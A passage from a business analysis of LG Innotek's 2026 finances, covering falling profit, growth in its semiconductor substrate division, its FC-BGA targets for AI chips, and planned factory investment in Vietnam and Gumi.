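| Mobility solutions | Communication modules and lights for cars | 481 | 8% | 6.8% |

Revenue passed 6 trillion won for the first time in a third quarter, but operating profit fell by 53 percent to 94.8 billion won, only 1.5 percent of revenue. The company blamed a fall in the dollar between buying materials and shipping products. The exchange rates used in Korean news reports support this explanation, with the dollar falling about 10 percent, from about 1,509 won in mid-June to 1,361 won in late September. With profit margins this thin, a fall of that size can outweigh strong sales.

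Profit had been much better in the second quarter, at 245.8 billion won, according to *LG이노텍, 2분기 영업익 2458억원…상반기 매출 첫 10조 돌파* (박, 2026). LG Innotek can probably afford to develop robot sensors while it waits for the market to grow, but its business depends so heavily on one customer and one exchange rate that it is an uncertain source of money for new factories.

### The substrate business

Substrates are already making LG Innotek's profit less dependent on cameras. The substrate division earned 135.7 billion won in operating profit in the first nine months of 2026, 69 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. According to 고, it provided 21.3 percent of the company's profit, twice its share in the same period of 2024, and its profit margin is about three times that of the camera division. The weak third quarter for cameras made the substrate division's share larger than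 it would be in a normal year.

Selling more substrates may not make LG Innotek less dependent on Apple, which buys substrates from it as well as cameras. Many of the company's substrates are for phones. Its strongest product is a substrate for the radio modules that connect phones to a network. Nam (2026), in *LG Innotek to co-develop large AI substrate with Big Tech firm*, puts its 2025 share among the five largest buyers of such modules at 65 percent. The company also makes small substrates for phone processors and low-power memory.

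LG Innotek hopes to find other customers for FC-BGA, the type of substrate used for large processors. *LG이노텍, 반도체 기판 만으로 2031년 영업익 1조 목표* (권, 2026) reported that the company was already supplying FC-BGA to two large technology companies in June. Its products for the main processors in PCs are in mass production, but those for AI are still to come.

### Progress since June

At a press conference on 16 June, LG Innotek set out a series of targets for its substrate business. It has made progress on some of them but has not reported reaching the first.

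| Target | June plan | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FC-BGA for server networks | Mass production likely from the second half of 2026 | No start reported |
| FC-BGA for AI training and use | Mass production from 2027 | First public display of a large version in September |
| Joint development with a North American company | "Tangible results" by the end of 2026 | No results reported |
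| Annual operating profit of 1 trillion won | By 2031 | 135.7 billion won in nine months |

Reports differ on whether LG Innotek was already selling FC-BGA for AI chips. In July, 박 wrote that growing sales of these products had helped the company's results. But in October, 권 wrote that LG Innotek would enter the markets for AI accelerators and servers in stages by 2028, and attributed the growth in FC-BGA to personal computers. The October account is more specific and fits the company's own plan better. Any earlier sales for AI were probably samples, small batches, or simpler parts that go into AI equipment.

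LG Innotek's target date for AI accelerators may also be moving. On 6 October, *LG이노텍, 美서 HBM 적용 패키지 특허 공개…AI 기판 IP 넓힌다* (황, 2026) reported a target of mass production in 2027. Three weeks later, the company was aiming to enter the market "by 2028". Both could be true if it starts with one product in 2027 and adds others, but the later wording leaves more room for delay.

At the trade show in September, LG Innotek displayed an FC-BGA substrate for AI accelerators that was more than 100 mm on each side. It also embeds chips in the substrate to shorten the connections between them. The US patent office published four of its applications in this field on 1 October, and one describes packages with high-bandwidth memory and an interposer. 황 points out that these are not granted patents and don't show that the company has a customer for the designs.

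To meet its ambitious profit target, the division would have to increase profit almost eightfold from 128.9 billion won in 2025, or by about 41 percent a year for six years. If profit in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the average of the first three, the division will earn about 181 billion won this year, 40 percent more than in 2025. That would put it on schedule, but it would have to keep up that pace for five more years, and much of the later growth depends on AI products that it doesn't yet mass-produce.

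### Very large substrates

Nam reports that customers are already asking LG Innotek about substrates measuring 200 mm on each side. Each has four times the area of a 100 mm substrate, and only four fit on a standard panel.

Substrates measuring 200 mm would be hard to make, as the earlier example of random defects shows. If 90 percent of 50 mm substrates are good, only about 19 percent of 200 mm substrates would be, because each covers 16 times the area. A factory would get less than one good 200 mm substrate per panel on average. To make two thirds of them good, it would have to cut defects until more than 97 percent of 50 mm substrates were good. LG Innotek may therefore receive enquiries about this size for years before anyone can make it at a reasonable price.

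### The unnamed North American customer

LG Innotek has not named the company it is developing large AI substrates with, and there may be more than one. Nam refers to a single "Big Tech" company but quotes Cho Ji-tae, the head of the substrate division, speaking of "North American customers". Cho said these customers had made financial commitments to secure LG Innotek's capacity.

The "Big Tech" company could be Nvidia, but the evidence points slightly against it. Nvidia named four substrate suppliers in October and November, and press reports listed three more companies it was in talks with. LG Innotek was in neither group, even though it was working with Nvidia on robot sensors at the time. This doesn't rule Nvidia out, because it might keep an early development project private. AMD, Intel, Broadcom and the cloud companies that design their own AI chips also need large substrates, and "Big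 Tech" describes the cloud companies at least as well as it describes Nvidia.

Cho also said that most of the world's substrate makers had advance orders through 2029, under "binding contracts with strong penalty clauses". If so, a buyer that cancels would have to compensate the supplier, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics may have similar protection in its agreement with Nvidia. But Cho was trying to persuade reporters that demand would last, and did not describe the terms of any particular contract.

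### New factories in Vietnam and Gumi

LG Innotek has little spare capacity for new customers. Its lines in the South Korean city of Gumi were already full in June, and its substrate plants were reported in mid-November to be running at effectively full capacity.

LG Innotek planned to start building a substrate plant in Vietnam in June. It expected to spend about 1 trillion won on substrates for phones and memory, and several hundred billion more on FC-BGA. *LG Innotek’s First-Half Revenue Exceeds 10 Trillion Won for the First Time* (Kim, 2026) put the Vietnam investment at 1.5 trillion won in July. That would leave about 500 billion won for FC-BGA if the amount for phone and memory substrates had not changed. Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to spend more than 13 times as much on FC-BGA in Sejong and Vietnam.

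This gap may narrow soon. *LG이노텍, FC-BGA 승부수…"반도체 기판, 5년 내 영업익 1조 달성할 것* (임, 2026) reported that in June LG Innotek was considering further investment in both Vietnam and Gumi, and 이 reported that the company would announce a large investment plan before the end of 2026. If most of the money goes to FC-BGA, the company is probably confident that its unnamed customers will place orders. Its move into AI processors is likely to be slower if most of the money goes to substrates for phones and memory.
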